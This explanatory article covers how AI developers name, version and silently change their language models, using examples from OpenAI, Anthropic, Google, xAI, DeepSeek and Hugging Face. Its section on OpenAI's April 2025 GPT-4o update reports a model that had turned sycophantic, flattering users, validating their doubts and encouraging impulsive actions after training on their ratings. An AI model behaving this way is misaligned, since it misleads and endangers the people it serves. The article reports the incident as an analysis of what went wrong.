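# The lack of common versioning and disclosure rules for AI models, and its effect on public trust

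## What is released when a company releases an AI model

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell access to large language models, programs that write text or code on request and increasingly carry out tasks on a computer. They release new models every few months and keep changing the old ones. They have no common rules for when a changed model counts as a new one, what its name or number must convey, or what its developer must publish about it. Anyone who relies on a test result, a safety report or their own past experience of a model has to ask whether that evidence is still about the model they are using.

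It is hard to say what a company has released, partly because "model" has two meanings. Engineers use the word for the weights, a very large set of numbers that determine how the program turns input into output, while customers use it for the product they type into. The product has many other components besides the weights, and most of them can change independently.

### From a training run to a product

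Work on a model such as Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic launched in June 2026, begins with pretraining. A program predicts each next fragment of text in an enormous collection and compares its prediction with the actual text. After each round of comparisons, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly so that similar predictions would be more accurate next time. The resulting model can continue almost any text but is a poor assistant. In the next stage, called fine-tuning or post-training, the developer trains the same weights further on examples of good answers and on tasks where a scoring system rewards some attempts over others. Anthropic describes this sequence for Claude Sonnet 5.5, a smaller model from September 2026, and says that the "substantial post-training" was meant to produce an effective assistant whose behaviour fits Claude's constitution, the document that sets out the values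 the company wants its models to have. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says that the company uses reinforcement learning, or training by reward, to make its models reason at length before they answer.

Training constantly changes a model's weights. To sell the model, the developer must choose one state of the weights, freeze it and give it an identifier. This frozen state is called a snapshot. Fable 5's identifier is `claude-fable-5`, which a customer's software sends to Anthropic to reach the model.

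Few people use a snapshot on its own. They use a deployed system, which consists of the weights and everything around them. One part is the system prompt, a block of text instructions that the company places before the user's own words and that the user normally does not see. Other parts are themselves AI models. Fable 5 comes with classifiers, which are separate models that look for requests about cybersecurity or about biology and chemistry, and for attempts at distillation, which means copying a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. When a classifier flags a request, the software sends it to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, and informs the user. Anthropic reported at launch that this happened in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions on average.

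On the same day, the company launched Claude Mythos 5 for a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. Mythos 5 is the same underlying model as Fable 5 with some safeguards lifted, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* lists it under a separate identifier, `claude-mythos-5`. The underlying model therefore has two names, and customers who request Fable 5 can also receive answers from a different model. In September, the company again released one model under two names, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes as "two configurations" of a single model.

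Tools are another part of the product that can change. A language model only produces output such as text, and the software around it turns some of that text into a web search, a calculation or a mouse click. OpenAI's reference page *GPT-6 Astra* lists web search, a code interpreter and computer use as supported tools for the model, the company's most capable public one at its launch. Improving the search engine can improve the model's answers even if its weights stay the same.

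Whoever runs a model can save memory, and therefore money, by storing its weights less exactly, a step called quantization. A hundred billion weights fill about 200 gigabytes at sixteen bits each and about 50 at four. The rounding can change what the model produces. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined the disclosure practices of nine developers and seven companies that host models. It found that one host, Together AI, ran gpt-oss-120b, a model that OpenAI published for download, in a four-bit format called MXFP4, while another, Groq, ran the same weights at a precision it did not disclose.

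OpenAI distinguishes between a model's weights and the system around them in its own testing. It ran its main benchmark of difficult safety cases on GPT-6 Astra without system-level safeguards to see how the model itself behaves. It then released the model with classifiers and a monitor for actions by the model that users and developers did not intend.

### Three layers of change

Abraham and Bucknall sort changes made after release into three layers: model, system and surface. A change at the model layer alters the weights. For example, when the Chinese developer DeepSeek upgraded the service behind the name `deepseek-chat` to DeepSeek V2.5, customers who kept using that name were served a model with new weights.

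A change at the system layer leaves the weights as they are and alters something around them, such as a prompt, a classifier, a routing rule or the amount of computation allowed per answer. For example, before releasing Fable 5, Anthropic found that it handled some conversations about suicide and self-harm worse than earlier models had. The company dealt with the problem largely by updating the system prompt of its chatbot, claude.ai, and left correcting the weights to future models.

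The surface layer is what a person gets through a particular product. For example, the claude.ai system prompt applies only on claude.ai. An app that another company builds on Fable 5 uses the same weights without that prompt, so it can answer the same question differently.

These layers overlap. Abraham and Bucknall count the replacement of one model by another in mid-conversation as a surface change, although the routing rule that causes it is in the system layer. They place quantization in the model layer, although a host can quantize a model without training anything. The scheme is still useful because it shows how much a rule about weights alone would leave out.

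### Chatbots, programming interfaces and downloadable weights

How much of this a user can keep fixed depends on how they reach the model. Chatbot users can keep very little fixed. They may be able to pick a model name from a menu, but the company chooses the snapshot, writes the system prompt, sets the filters and decides when to replace any of them.

An application programming interface (API) lets one company's software send requests to another's. An API customer names a model in every request, usually writes the system prompt, and can stay with one snapshot while newer ones come out. Ted Sanders, a research manager at OpenAI, said that if the company changed a model it would release it under a new name in the API, with `chatgpt-4o-latest` as an explicit exception (quoted in Willison, 2025). Anthropic makes a similar commitment in *Model IDs and versioning* about the weights and configuration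 behind each model ID, but notes that the request router, the safety classifiers and the sampling logic (the step that picks each next word from the probabilities the model has calculated) can all change under a fixed ID, and that customers occasionally notice small differences. Each ID also has its own retirement schedule, so a customer can delay a change of model but not avoid it indefinitely.

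A model's behavior may also depend on how customers access it. *OpenAI Responses API changes models' behavior*, an informal research post, reports that fine-tuned models behaved differently through one of OpenAI's interfaces, though the cause was still under investigation. Abraham and Bucknall note that Microsoft's Azure cloud, which resells OpenAI's models, applies a default content filter that OpenAI's own API lacks. Two customers can therefore use the same OpenAI model and get different refusals.

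Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download. A downloaded copy stays the same until its holder changes it, and the developer cannot update or recall it. Whoever runs the copy may fine-tune it, quantize it, or remove its filters. But large models need expensive hardware, so many users rent them from a host, which can change the model they use just as a developer can for its API customers. Groq, for instance, automatically redirects requests for older versions of Meta's Llama models to newer ones.

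### Snapshot, alias and family

A customer's request can name either a snapshot, which is a fixed set of weights, or an alias, which the company can later point to a different snapshot. `claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929` is a snapshot, with its date at the end of the name. `claude-sonnet-4-5` is an alias that Anthropic points to the most recent dated snapshot of that version. A model family is a product line sold under one name. OpenAI's *Changelog*, a dated list of changes to the company's API, records the release of the three models in the GPT-5.6 family, Sol, Terra and Luna, which differ in capability and cost. The name "GPT-5.6" covers all three, but in a request OpenAI treats `gpt-5.6` as an alias for `gpt-5.6-sol`.

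The form of a name does not show whether it is a snapshot or an alias. Anthropic dropped dates from its identifiers with the 4.6 generation, so the snapshot `claude-sonnet-4-6` has the same form as the alias `claude-sonnet-4-5`. The company calls it a "common misconception" that the newer undated names lead to whatever version is latest. For GPT-6 Astra, the only snapshot on OpenAI's list is the undated `gpt-6-astra`. Several entries in OpenAI's changelog also use the word "snapshot" for `chat-latest`, which works as an alias because the company regularly re-points it at the latest model in ChatGPT.

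### Semantic versioning, and why models fit it badly

Ordinary software has a well-known convention for numbering changes, because programs depend on parts that other people write and revise. *Semantic Versioning 2.0.0*, originally written by Tom Preston-Werner, a cofounder of the code-hosting site GitHub, sets out the rules. A version number takes the form MAJOR.MINOR.PATCH, and a developer who raises one of the three parts makes a specific promise to everyone whose software relies on the package.

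| Part raised | Example | What the developer promises |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PATCH | 3.1.0 to 3.1.1 | Only bug fixes; existing uses still work |
| MINOR | 3.1.0 to 3.2.0 | New functions; existing uses still work |
| MAJOR | 3.1.0 to 4.0.0 | Incompatible changes; existing uses may break |

In SemVer's example, a program called Firetruck needs a feature that a package called Ladder introduced in version 3.1.0. Firetruck's developer can tell the computer to accept any Ladder version that is at least 3.1.0 but below 4.0.0. Later fixes and additions then arrive without anyone having to read the code, although SemVer still advises developers to check that upgrades work as advertised.

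The scheme forbids developers to change a version after releasing it, so any change has to appear in a new version. It also requires them to declare a public interface, a precise description of what the software accepts and returns. The rest of the scheme depends on this description, because "compatible" means compatible with it and a bug is behaviour that departs from it.

The ban on modifying a release carries over easily to AI models, at least for the weights, but the requirement to describe exactly what is released does not. An AI company can describe its API exactly, including which additions count as harmless. OpenAI's *API Overview* still lists the interface version as 2020-10-01, although the models behind it have changed many times. OpenAI gives no comparable assurance for the models. It warns that prompting behaviour between snapshots "is subject to change" and advises customers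 to pin a version and run their own tests.

No one could write down what a language model should return for every possible input. The closest substitute is a document such as OpenAI's Model Spec, which OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe as a "living document outlining intended model behavior". It is written in general terms, and OpenAI revises it. In August 2026, the company clarified, among other things, how assistants should handle false premises. After such a revision, an unchanged model may fit the specification better or worse than before.

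Suppose a developer retrains a model to give shorter answers. A user who had complained of padding would call this a bug fix, or PATCH, but a company whose software expects three paragraphs and now receives one would call it a MAJOR change. Neither is wrong, since there is no agreed description of the model's behavior to judge the change against. Because of sampling, the same snapshot can also answer a question differently on two occasions, so a single changed answer does not prove that the developer changed anything. FINOS's *Foundation Model Versioning*, part of an AI governance framework, adds that one update may change the architecture, the training data and the settings used to run the model. It also lists the lack of accepted versioning practices among the difficulties.

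A developer could make a narrower promise, for example that output will always fit a stated format or that scores on a fixed set of tests will not fall. The developer could honestly attach that promise to a version number, but the promise would cover only the format and what the tests measure.

### What a version rule has to settle

Any rule for AI models has to establish what changed, whether the change matters, and whom the developer must tell. OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September 2026. Three days later, it fixed a bug in image encoding, the step that turns a picture into numbers a model can process. The bug had degraded both models' understanding of images, but their identifiers stayed the same after the fix.

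In its changelog entry on the GPT-6 Sol repair, OpenAI identified the faulty step but did not say whether any weights had changed. Whether the repair mattered depended on the customer, and OpenAI advised those who use images to rerun their evaluations. After a similar repair to GPT-5.4 in March, it had ended the changelog entry with "No action is required." In February, it had made GPT-5.2 run about 40 per cent faster without changing the weights. Every API customer could notice the difference, but by OpenAI's account the model was the same. OpenAI published all three notices in a changelog for developers. Someone whose photograph an app misread on 23 September because the app ran on GPT-6 Sol would have had little reason to look there.

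## How developers name and number their models

People who never read a developer's changelog still see the model's name in a chatbot's menu, on an invoice or in a news report, and it is often the only version information they get. Each developer decides what to put in the name, so a missing date or the word "preview" can mean different things at different companies.

### What the parts of a name mean

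OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, the developer of the Grok models, all document how their names work.

| Developer | Example | Number | Tier name | Dates and labels | Name that stays fixed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | `gpt-6.1-sol` | Generation | Astra, Sol, Terra, Luna | No date on recent models | A listed snapshot, such as `gpt-6-astra` |
| Anthropic | `claude-opus-5-5` | Major and minor version | Fable, Opus, Sonnet, Haiku | Date only before the 4.6 generation | Every full model ID |
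| Google | `gemini-3.8-flash` | Version | Pro, Flash, Flash-Lite | "preview", "latest", "experimental" | Stable names, which "usually don't change" |
| xAI | `grok-4.7` | Version | "fast" on some models | "latest", or a date | A name that ends in a date |

OpenAI adopted its present naming scheme in June 2026. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says that the number stands for the generation, while Sol, Terra and Luna are "durable capability tiers that can advance on their own cadence". Sol was then the flagship, Terra the balanced model for everyday work and Luna the fast, cheap one. The tiers have since advanced separately, and in November OpenAI's developer guide *Using GPT-6* offered GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6 Luna side by side.

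The ranking of the tiers has also changed. Astra, a tier added since June, is now the highest, and OpenAI now describes Sol as "balanced", the word it previously used for Terra. A company that chose Sol in June because it was OpenAI's flagship, and has moved to each new Sol since, no longer has the flagship.

OpenAI did not explain in its June announcement what a step from 6 to 6.1 means, and the November guide groups both under one "GPT-6 model family". GPT-6 Sol accepts `none` as its reasoning effort, the setting for how much the model reasons before it answers, but GPT-6.1 Sol does not. With that setting, GPT-6 Sol can also call tools through the Chat Completions interface, whereas GPT-6.1 Sol can call them only through the Responses interface. A program that relies on either feature will fail after a switch to 6.1 until someone edits it. Semantic versioning requires a new major number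 for such a change, but OpenAI gives it a minor one and tells customers to read the migration guidance before switching.

Anthropic's identifiers consist of a tier name, a major number and usually a minor number, though Claude Opus 5 has no minor number. The company promises a new identifier for every updated version, but its naming rules do not specify when an update gets a new major number. The numbers also do not rank models across tiers. Claude Opus 5.5 has a higher number than Claude Fable 5.2 but belongs to a lower tier and costs half as much, at $4 per million input tokens (fragments of text) compared with $8.

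Google labels its model names as stable, latest or preview. A stable name refers to a specific model, and Google says that stable models "usually don't change", a weaker promise than Anthropic's. A name containing "latest" is an alias that Google can point to a newer model. On 19 May 2026, Google pointed `gemini-flash-latest` to the new Gemini 3.5 Flash, according to Tech Dev Notes (2026), a site that logs changes to developers' documentation. "Preview" marks a version that is not yet generally available and that Google may withdraw. On 25 May, Google shut down `gemini-3.1-flash-lite-preview` and directed customers to `gemini-3.1-flash-lite`.

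Google and OpenAI have used the word "preview" differently. At Google, the label does not mean that a model is weak. In July, Google still listed Gemini 3.1 Pro as a preview and advertised its "advanced intelligence", two months after the smaller Gemini 3.5 Flash had become generally available. OpenAI has used the word to mean restricted access. At the US government's request, it first released GPT-5.6 as a "limited preview" to a small group of trusted partners. It opened the model to everyone else later.

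xAI generally points a bare model name to the latest stable version and a name ending in `-latest` to the newest version, stable or not. Only a name ending in a date refers to one specific release. The company says its aliases help users move to "the next version of the same model", which suggests that it regards a new date as a new version and a new number as a new model.

xAI's numbers can also mislead. The catalogue of Sim, a service that tracks models from several developers, includes both `grok-4.20-0309-reasoning` and `grok-4.3`. Read as a decimal, 4.20 is lower than 4.3. Semantic versioning treats each part as a whole number, so there 4.20 would come seventeen minor releases after 4.3. Only one of the two identifiers has a date in it, and a reader who has nothing but the names cannot tell which model is newer.

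Undated model names that look alike come with different guarantees. `claude-opus-5-5` and OpenAI's `gpt-6-astra` each refer to a fixed version, while `gemini-3.8-flash` usually stays the same. Under xAI's general rule, `grok-4.7` is an alias, so the model behind it can change.

Meta, DeepSeek and the French developer Mistral also have versioned identifiers. Abraham and Bucknall found dated or other versioned identifiers at all nine developers they examined, although only five documented one that customers could pin. Meta numbers its Muse Spark models in small steps, such as 1.1 and 1.3. DeepSeek also numbers its models, but it kept the single API name `deepseek-chat` across several versions.

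### Two models called Claude 3.5 Sonnet

In the best-known case of two models sharing a name, Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 and a different model, also called Claude 3.5 Sonnet, that October.

The two models did have different identifiers. On Anthropic's own API, the first was `claude-3-5-sonnet-20240620` and the second was `claude-3-5-sonnet-20241022`. Amazon's and Google's cloud services, which also sold both models, added "v1" to the first identifier and "v2" to the second. Anthropic assured developers that models with the same snapshot date were identical on every platform and did not change. An application that specified the June date in its code continued to use the June model.

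After the October release, a test score or a complaint about "Claude 3.5 Sonnet" could refer to either the June or the October model. To tell which, a reader was better off with the full identifier than the date of the test, because a tester could still request the June snapshot after the October one came out.

Programmers who used an alias could also lose track of which model they were using. Anthropic offered aliases such as `claude-3-opus-latest` for convenience during development. A 2025 version of Anthropic's *Models overview* said that the company moved its aliases to a new snapshot "typically within a week of the new release".

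Anthropic has since changed the format twice. It first moved the tier name ahead of the number, so `claude-3-5-sonnet-20241022` has the same parts as `claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929` in a different order. Then, with the 4.6 generation, it dropped the date and made the short form the fixed identifier. The new format contains only a tier name and a number. Anthropic states that an updated version "ships under a new model ID", so to release a second, different Claude Sonnet 4.6, it would have to use a new number or extend the format. This almost rules out a repeat of October 2024.

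Since the change, a customer who reads `claude-opus-5-5` in an old log can no longer tell from the identifier how old the model is. Identifiers also still differ between platforms. The model called `claude-fable-5-2` on Anthropic's own API has to be written as `global.anthropic.claude-fable-5-2`, or a similar name with a regional prefix, on one of Amazon's interfaces. An auditor comparing records from two clouds therefore needs Anthropic's conversion list.

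### The first week of September 2026

Four large developers released models within three days at the start of September 2026, according to IT之家's *科技巨头密集更新AI模型，“模型疲劳”问题凸显* (2026), a Chinese summary of a report by the American broadcaster CNBC. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 on Tuesday. Meta followed with Muse Spark 1.3 and Google with Gemini 3.8 Flash on Wednesday, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on Thursday.

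A buyer who knew each company's scheme could infer from those five names that four models continued an existing line under a higher number and that the fifth began what OpenAI called "a new generation of intelligence". Gemini 3.8 Flash had no "preview" in its name, so the buyer could also conclude that it was a finished release. Tech Dev Notes' *Gemini Docs* (2026) confirms that Google made it generally available that day.

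The five names covered four models, because Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, like Fable 5 and Mythos 5 before them, are one model with different safeguards. Different names at Anthropic can therefore mean different models, as with Opus and Sonnet, or the same model with different safeguards.

The names also did not show how the developers had made the models. Noah Faro, the technical lead of Farsight, an AI company in finance, told CNBC that most of the releases from Anthropic, Meta and Google that week were "point releases", meaning upgrades of existing models. He counted GPT-6 Astra as a new model. The version numbers are consistent with this reading, but Anthropic's naming rules do not require it to build every 5.1 on a 5.0, so a buyer who wants to know has to look for a statement about the training.

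Above all, a buyer could not tell from a version number how large an improvement was. Gemini 3.8 Flash is numbered 0.1 higher than Gemini 3.7 Flash, and Google's *Developer's guide to Gemini 3.8 Flash* gives scores for both.

| Test | Gemini 3.7 Flash | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (work on a command line) | 81.6% | 90.8% |
| τ³-bench Banking | 30.9% | 38.1% |
| SWE-Atlas | 48.0% | 51.9% |
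| CharXiv | 84.5% | 86.2% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 60.4% | 61.6% |
| GDP.pdf | 34.0% | 35.0% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 45.7% | 45.4% |

On the command-line test, the newer model failed about half as many tasks as its predecessor. On Humanity's Last Exam it scored 0.3 points lower, a difference too small to mean much. A company that uses Gemini for automated coding would probably consider this a large upgrade, but one that uses it to answer difficult factual questions might not notice a change. *'New and Improved' in AI Models, Anthropic, OpenAI & Google. ARD #154* (Parekh, 2026) reports that an equally small step in Anthropic's numbering, from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1, came with a claimed score more than twice as high on a test of scientific work.

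Version numbers from different companies have no common unit. Muse Spark 1.3 has a lower number than Gemini 3.8 Flash because Meta started counting later, so the numbers don't show which model is more advanced. To compare them, a buyer has to use the published test results, which have their own problems. In *Model cards...collect ‘em all?*, Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026) tried to condense the documents for that week's releases, among others, to the size of a trading card. They found that developers often run different tests and that, where two developers report the same test, they may have used different versions, tools or settings.

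Users of the same model can also run it at different settings. GPT-6 Astra has five levels of reasoning effort, from `low` to `max`. *Introducing GPT-5.6 series*, a set of notes on OpenAI's developer forum, describes "pro" as an additional setting in that series, not a separate model name. Two people can therefore both have used GPT-5.6 Sol even if one paid for far more computation per answer.

CNBC reported on the burden of keeping up with new models. Zhen Lu, chief executive of the AI company Runpod, called "model fatigue" a real problem. Suresh Vasudevan, who runs Clockwork Systems, said his company might test only five of the ten models it wanted to evaluate for a task, because the tests use expensive computing capacity. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that developers were all releasing faster, and attributed that week's many releases partly to people returning from their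 summer holidays.

These remarks come from a few executives, who complain more about the pace of releases than about the names. Clearer names might help Vasudevan choose which five models to leave out, though he would still have to run tests. A buyer who knew that a release changed only the safeguards, or only the speed, could skip some of the testing.

### Version numbers on Hugging Face

Commercial developers release few enough models that a determined buyer can learn each developer's naming scheme. That is impossible on Hugging Face, the largest platform for sharing models that anyone can download. Each release has its own repository, or online folder, which the owner can name freely, and the platform has no official system of version numbers.

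Ajibode, Bangash and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Semantic Versioning of Open Pre-trained Language Model Releases on Hugging Face*, studied how owners use this freedom. They first examined 50 randomly chosen language models by hand. They then analysed 52,227 releases, leaving out models with fewer than a million parameters (weights), and compared the names and documentation with the changes in the files.

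"Towards Semantic Versioning of Open Pre-trained Language Model Releases on Hugging Face" counted 148 different naming practices. Some owners put a version in the name, as in `mxbai-rerank-large-v1`, and others named only the original model and the change they had made to it, as in `llama-2-finetune`. One owner gave the names `test_classifier` and `emotion_text_classifier` to two models with the same base and nearly identical configurations.

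In 40.87 per cent of the cases where an owner changed a model's weight files, neither the version in the name nor the documentation reflected the change. People who downloaded a model before and after such a change could have different models under the same name and be unable to tell from the name or documentation.

The names were also a poor guide to origin. The 52,227 models descended from only 299 base models, mostly through fine-tuning or quantization, but just 17 per cent of the derived models had a word for the method in their names. Only 15.6 per cent of releases included any information about the training data.

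Ajibode and colleagues compared releases that raised a model's major version number with releases that raised the minor one, and sorted the changes into nine categories. Major releases had an average of 31 changes and minor releases 10, but the two did not differ significantly in how the changes were distributed across the categories. The researchers conclude that owners often choose between major and minor arbitrarily.

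That conclusion slightly overstates the figures. A major number came with about three times as many changes, so it roughly indicated how much the owner had altered. But it didn't indicate what kind of change to expect, which users need to know to decide whether an upgrade is safe. The sample also consists largely of adaptations by people and organizations of every size, so the percentages are weak evidence about OpenAI or Google. They do show what happens when thousands of developers name models without a shared rule, even on a platform whose users mostly come from software development, which has had such a rule for years.

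### The case for loose naming

Developers have reasons to keep control over how they name their models. A product name has to help people choose, and a strict technical code would do that badly. OpenAI argues that its tiers give customers clearer choices "across intelligence, speed, and cost". Someone who needs a cheap model for sorting email can remember "Luna" without knowing how OpenAI trained it. OpenAI can also update each tier separately, so it can release a better Sol without waiting for a better Luna.

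A developer that chooses a version number by judgement can also be more honest than one that follows a rule. The software engineer Addy Osmani makes this argument in *Notes on GPT-5.6 "Sol"*, where he calls the choice of 5.6 over 6.0 "honest expectation-setting", since a 6.0 that behaved like the previous generation "would only burn trust". A rule that required a new whole number for every newly pretrained model, for example, could have forced OpenAI to promise more than it delivered. But the argument depends on the developer's restraint. Another company could call a modest update 6.0, and buyers would have no standard to hold it to.

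The lack of a single scale of improvement is a stronger reason. The trade publication Techzine calls naming conventions subjective, but judges that Anthropic was right to start a new number with Fable 5, and that the name GPT-5 signalled a change of underlying method from GPT-4o. Osmani looks at how the model behaves, and Faro at whether the developer built it from scratch. These tests can give different results for the same model. If a developer trained a new model from scratch with its old methods and got much the same behaviour, Faro would count it as new and the other two would not. A standards body that wanted to fix the meaning of "6.0" would have to pick one of these tests, and customers who cared about another would be no better informed.

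A company can market a model under any name and still give every set of weights an identifier that it never reuses. Anthropic did so with both versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The confusion arose because people referred to the model by its product name, which was the same for both versions.

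## How a model can change while its name stays the same

Even a unique identifier for each set of weights does not cover the prompts, filters and serving software around them. Abraham and Bucknall define a silent update as a change that materially affects users' experience without a public notice linking it to a named version and a date. Some silent updates are deliberate, and others are faults the developer has not yet noticed.

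### The routes of change

A model can change under the same name in six main ways.

| Route | What changes | What the user sees | Does the name change? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alias pointed to a new snapshot | The weights | The same alias, with different answers | No |
| Further training | The weights | In an API, often a new snapshot to choose; in a chatbot, the same menu entry | Only if the developer gives the result a new identifier |
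| Revised system prompt or filter | Text or classifiers around the weights | A different tone, length or rate of refusal | No |
| New routing rule | Which model answers | Another model's answers, with or without a notice | No |
| Lower numerical precision | How exactly the computer stores the weights or calculates with them | Often nothing obvious; sometimes faster or worse answers | No |
| Fault in the serving software | How the computer runs the model | Errors that come and go | No |

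The first two routes often go together. A developer trains a model further, freezes the result as a new snapshot and points the old name at it. DeepSeek did this with `deepseek-v4-flash` on 31 July 2026. According to DeepSeek's *Change Log* (2026), the new version had the same architecture and size as the preview it replaced and differed only in post-training. Customers received it without changing their code. Chatbot users usually have no snapshot name to look up. Abraham and Bucknall checked seven developers that run both a chatbot and an API, and none disclosed which dated snapshot the chatbot used.

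On 16 April 2026, Anthropic added two sentences to the system prompt of Claude Code, its programming assistant, to make a new model, Claude Opus 4.7, less wordy. The sentences limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final responses to 100 words, unless a task needed more. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* explains that weeks of internal testing had shown no harm, but one test in a later, broader set showed a 3 per cent drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic removed the sentences on 20 April. Both models correctly kept their names throughout because their weights had not changed.

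A company can route a request to a different model from the one named on the user's screen. In February 2026, OpenAI was sending some requests for GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, to the older GPT-5.2 when automated checks flagged them as possible cybersecurity work. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* acknowledges that the checks could mistake other activity for such work. At that point, only a test version of one Codex program told users about the switch, and notices in the other programs were planned within days. In *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a thread on the company's developer forum, a user quoted a message from OpenAI that also describes the notices as planned. Until they were added, a programmer could judge GPT-5.3-Codex by answers that came from GPT-5.2.

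Users have since reported something similar in another forum thread, *Possible GPT-5.6 Sol routing mismatch*. They had selected GPT-5.6, but data from the server identified the model as GPT-5.5-mini. One user had also received a warning about suspicious activity on the account, so the switch may have been a security measure. These are users' own reports and do not establish how often such switches happened.

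### Ten releases of deepseek-chat

The API name `deepseek-chat` is the clearest example of an alias whose underlying model changed. DeepSeek used the name for ten releases between May 2024 and December 2025.

| Date | Model behind `deepseek-chat` | Change that DeepSeek reported |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 17 May 2024 | V2-0517 | Score for following instructions up from 63.9% to 77.6% |
| 28 June 2024 | V2-0628 | Score on a mathematics test up from 55.0% to 71.0% |
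| 5 September 2024 | V2.5 | Merger with a separate programming model |
| 10 December 2024 | V2.5-1210 | Score on another mathematics test up from 74.8% to 82.8% |
| 26 December 2024 | V3 | New main version |
| 24 March 2025 | V3-0324 | Score on a mathematics competition up from 39.6 to 59.4 |
| 21 August 2025 | V3.1 | One model for answers with and without step-by-step reasoning |
| 22 September 2025 | V3.1-Terminus | Less mixing of Chinese and English |
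| 29 September 2025 | V3.2-Exp | Details in a separate document |
| 1 December 2025 | V3.2 | Details in a separate document |

The releases came about two months apart on average, but the intervals varied widely. V3-0324 stayed in place for almost five months and V3.1-Terminus for a week. A company that tested `deepseek-chat` on 26 September 2025 would have tested a model that DeepSeek replaced three days later.

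None of these updates was silent by Abraham and Bucknall's definition, because DeepSeek published a version name and a date for each. But a customer's records would contain only `deepseek-chat` for the whole period. To find out which model had written an old answer, the customer would need the answer's date and DeepSeek's changelog. Even the changelog can mislead. In the entry for DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from January 2025, DeepSeek tells customers that the name `deepseek-reasoner` will give them DeepSeek-V3.

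DeepSeek said in September 2024 that it was keeping the old names for backward compatibility. Programs written for the earlier model would still run, but the large jumps in the table suggest that many of the answers they received changed.

In April 2026, DeepSeek pointed `deepseek-chat` at another model, V4 Flash, and gave customers three months' notice that it would retire the name on 24 July. The replacement name, `deepseek-v4-flash`, included a version number, but when DeepSeek retired V4 Flash in September, it temporarily routed that name to V4.1 Flash, a model with a new architecture. It also introduced an unnumbered name, `deepseek-flash`, for the latest version. On 17 October, it put an updated model behind `deepseek-flash`, as it had done with `deepseek-chat`, and the score on Humanity's Last Exam rose from 36.8 to 42.6.

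### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

DeepSeek announced its changes and presented them as improvements. In April 2025, OpenAI changed GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, without announcing it, and soon had to withdraw the change. The model had become sycophantic, meaning that its answers catered to users at the expense of good advice. As well as praising them, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

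OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how GPT-4o changed while keeping the same name. The company had made five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness in about a year. For each update, staff test many small training adjustments separately, then combine them in a single model. The April update combined changes meant to make better use of users' feedback, the chatbot's memory and fresher data.

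In one of the adjustments, OpenAI added ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a new reward signal in reinforcement learning. People sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them, and the new signal weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. OpenAI's early assessment was that each adjustment had looked beneficial on its own but that the combination may have caused the problem.

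Before the launch, a few of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. But the results of its standard tests looked good, none of the tests OpenAI required for a launch measured sycophancy, and a small group of users who tried the new version liked it. OpenAI gave the users' reaction more weight than the testers' concerns.

OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, user feedback and internal signals had convinced the company that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In less than a week, a person using "GPT-4o" could have used the old model, the new model, the new model with a different prompt, and then the old model again.

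OpenAI did not announce the update because it expected the effect to be fairly subtle, and it later admitted that its release notes contained too little information. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT’s sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) reported that OpenAI published its first public explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, on 29 April. This was five days after the rollout began, and the detailed account followed on 2 May. By then, users had complained widely.

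Afterwards, OpenAI said it would treat problems with a model's personality or reliability as grounds for stopping a launch, even if the usual measurements looked good. It began adding tests for sycophancy to its launch process and planned an optional trial phase for some updates. It also promised to list known limitations and to announce changes to ChatGPT's models, whether or not it thought them subtle. The promise to announce changes addresses the failure in April, when OpenAI decided what to tell users based on how noticeable it expected the change to be.

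### The faults in Claude in August and September 2025

OpenAI recognized its mistake within three days, partly because the change reached everyone and shifted the model's behavior in one direction. Anthropic had a harder problem in the summer of 2025, when some users complained of poor answers while others saw nothing unusual. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traces the complaints to three overlapping faults in the software that runs its models.

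On 5 August, a routing error began sending some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for an upcoming version that could take in a million tokens at once. The error affected 0.8 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests at first. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers made it much more common, and it reached 16 per cent of requests in the worst hour on 31 August. About 30 per cent of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong servers. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first, so a user could get a series of bad answers.

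The second fault came from a wrong setting on some servers on 25 August. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. Some people who asked questions in English got answers containing Thai or Chinese characters, and others got code with obvious errors.

The third fault arose from an attempted repair. Before the software picks the next token, it has to find the most probable candidates. Claude's models are too large for one chip, so several chips have to compare their results. Some calculations ran at 16-bit precision and others at 32-bit, so the chips could get different answers about which token was most probable, and the software sometimes dropped the best one. Anthropic had worked around this in December 2024. In late August 2025, it rewrote the code to remove the cause and took out the workaround, which had been hiding another bug. This bug was in a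 shortcut for finding the most probable tokens quickly, which sometimes returned completely wrong results. It depended on seemingly unrelated factors, such as whether debugging tools were running, and the same prompt could succeed once and fail the next time.

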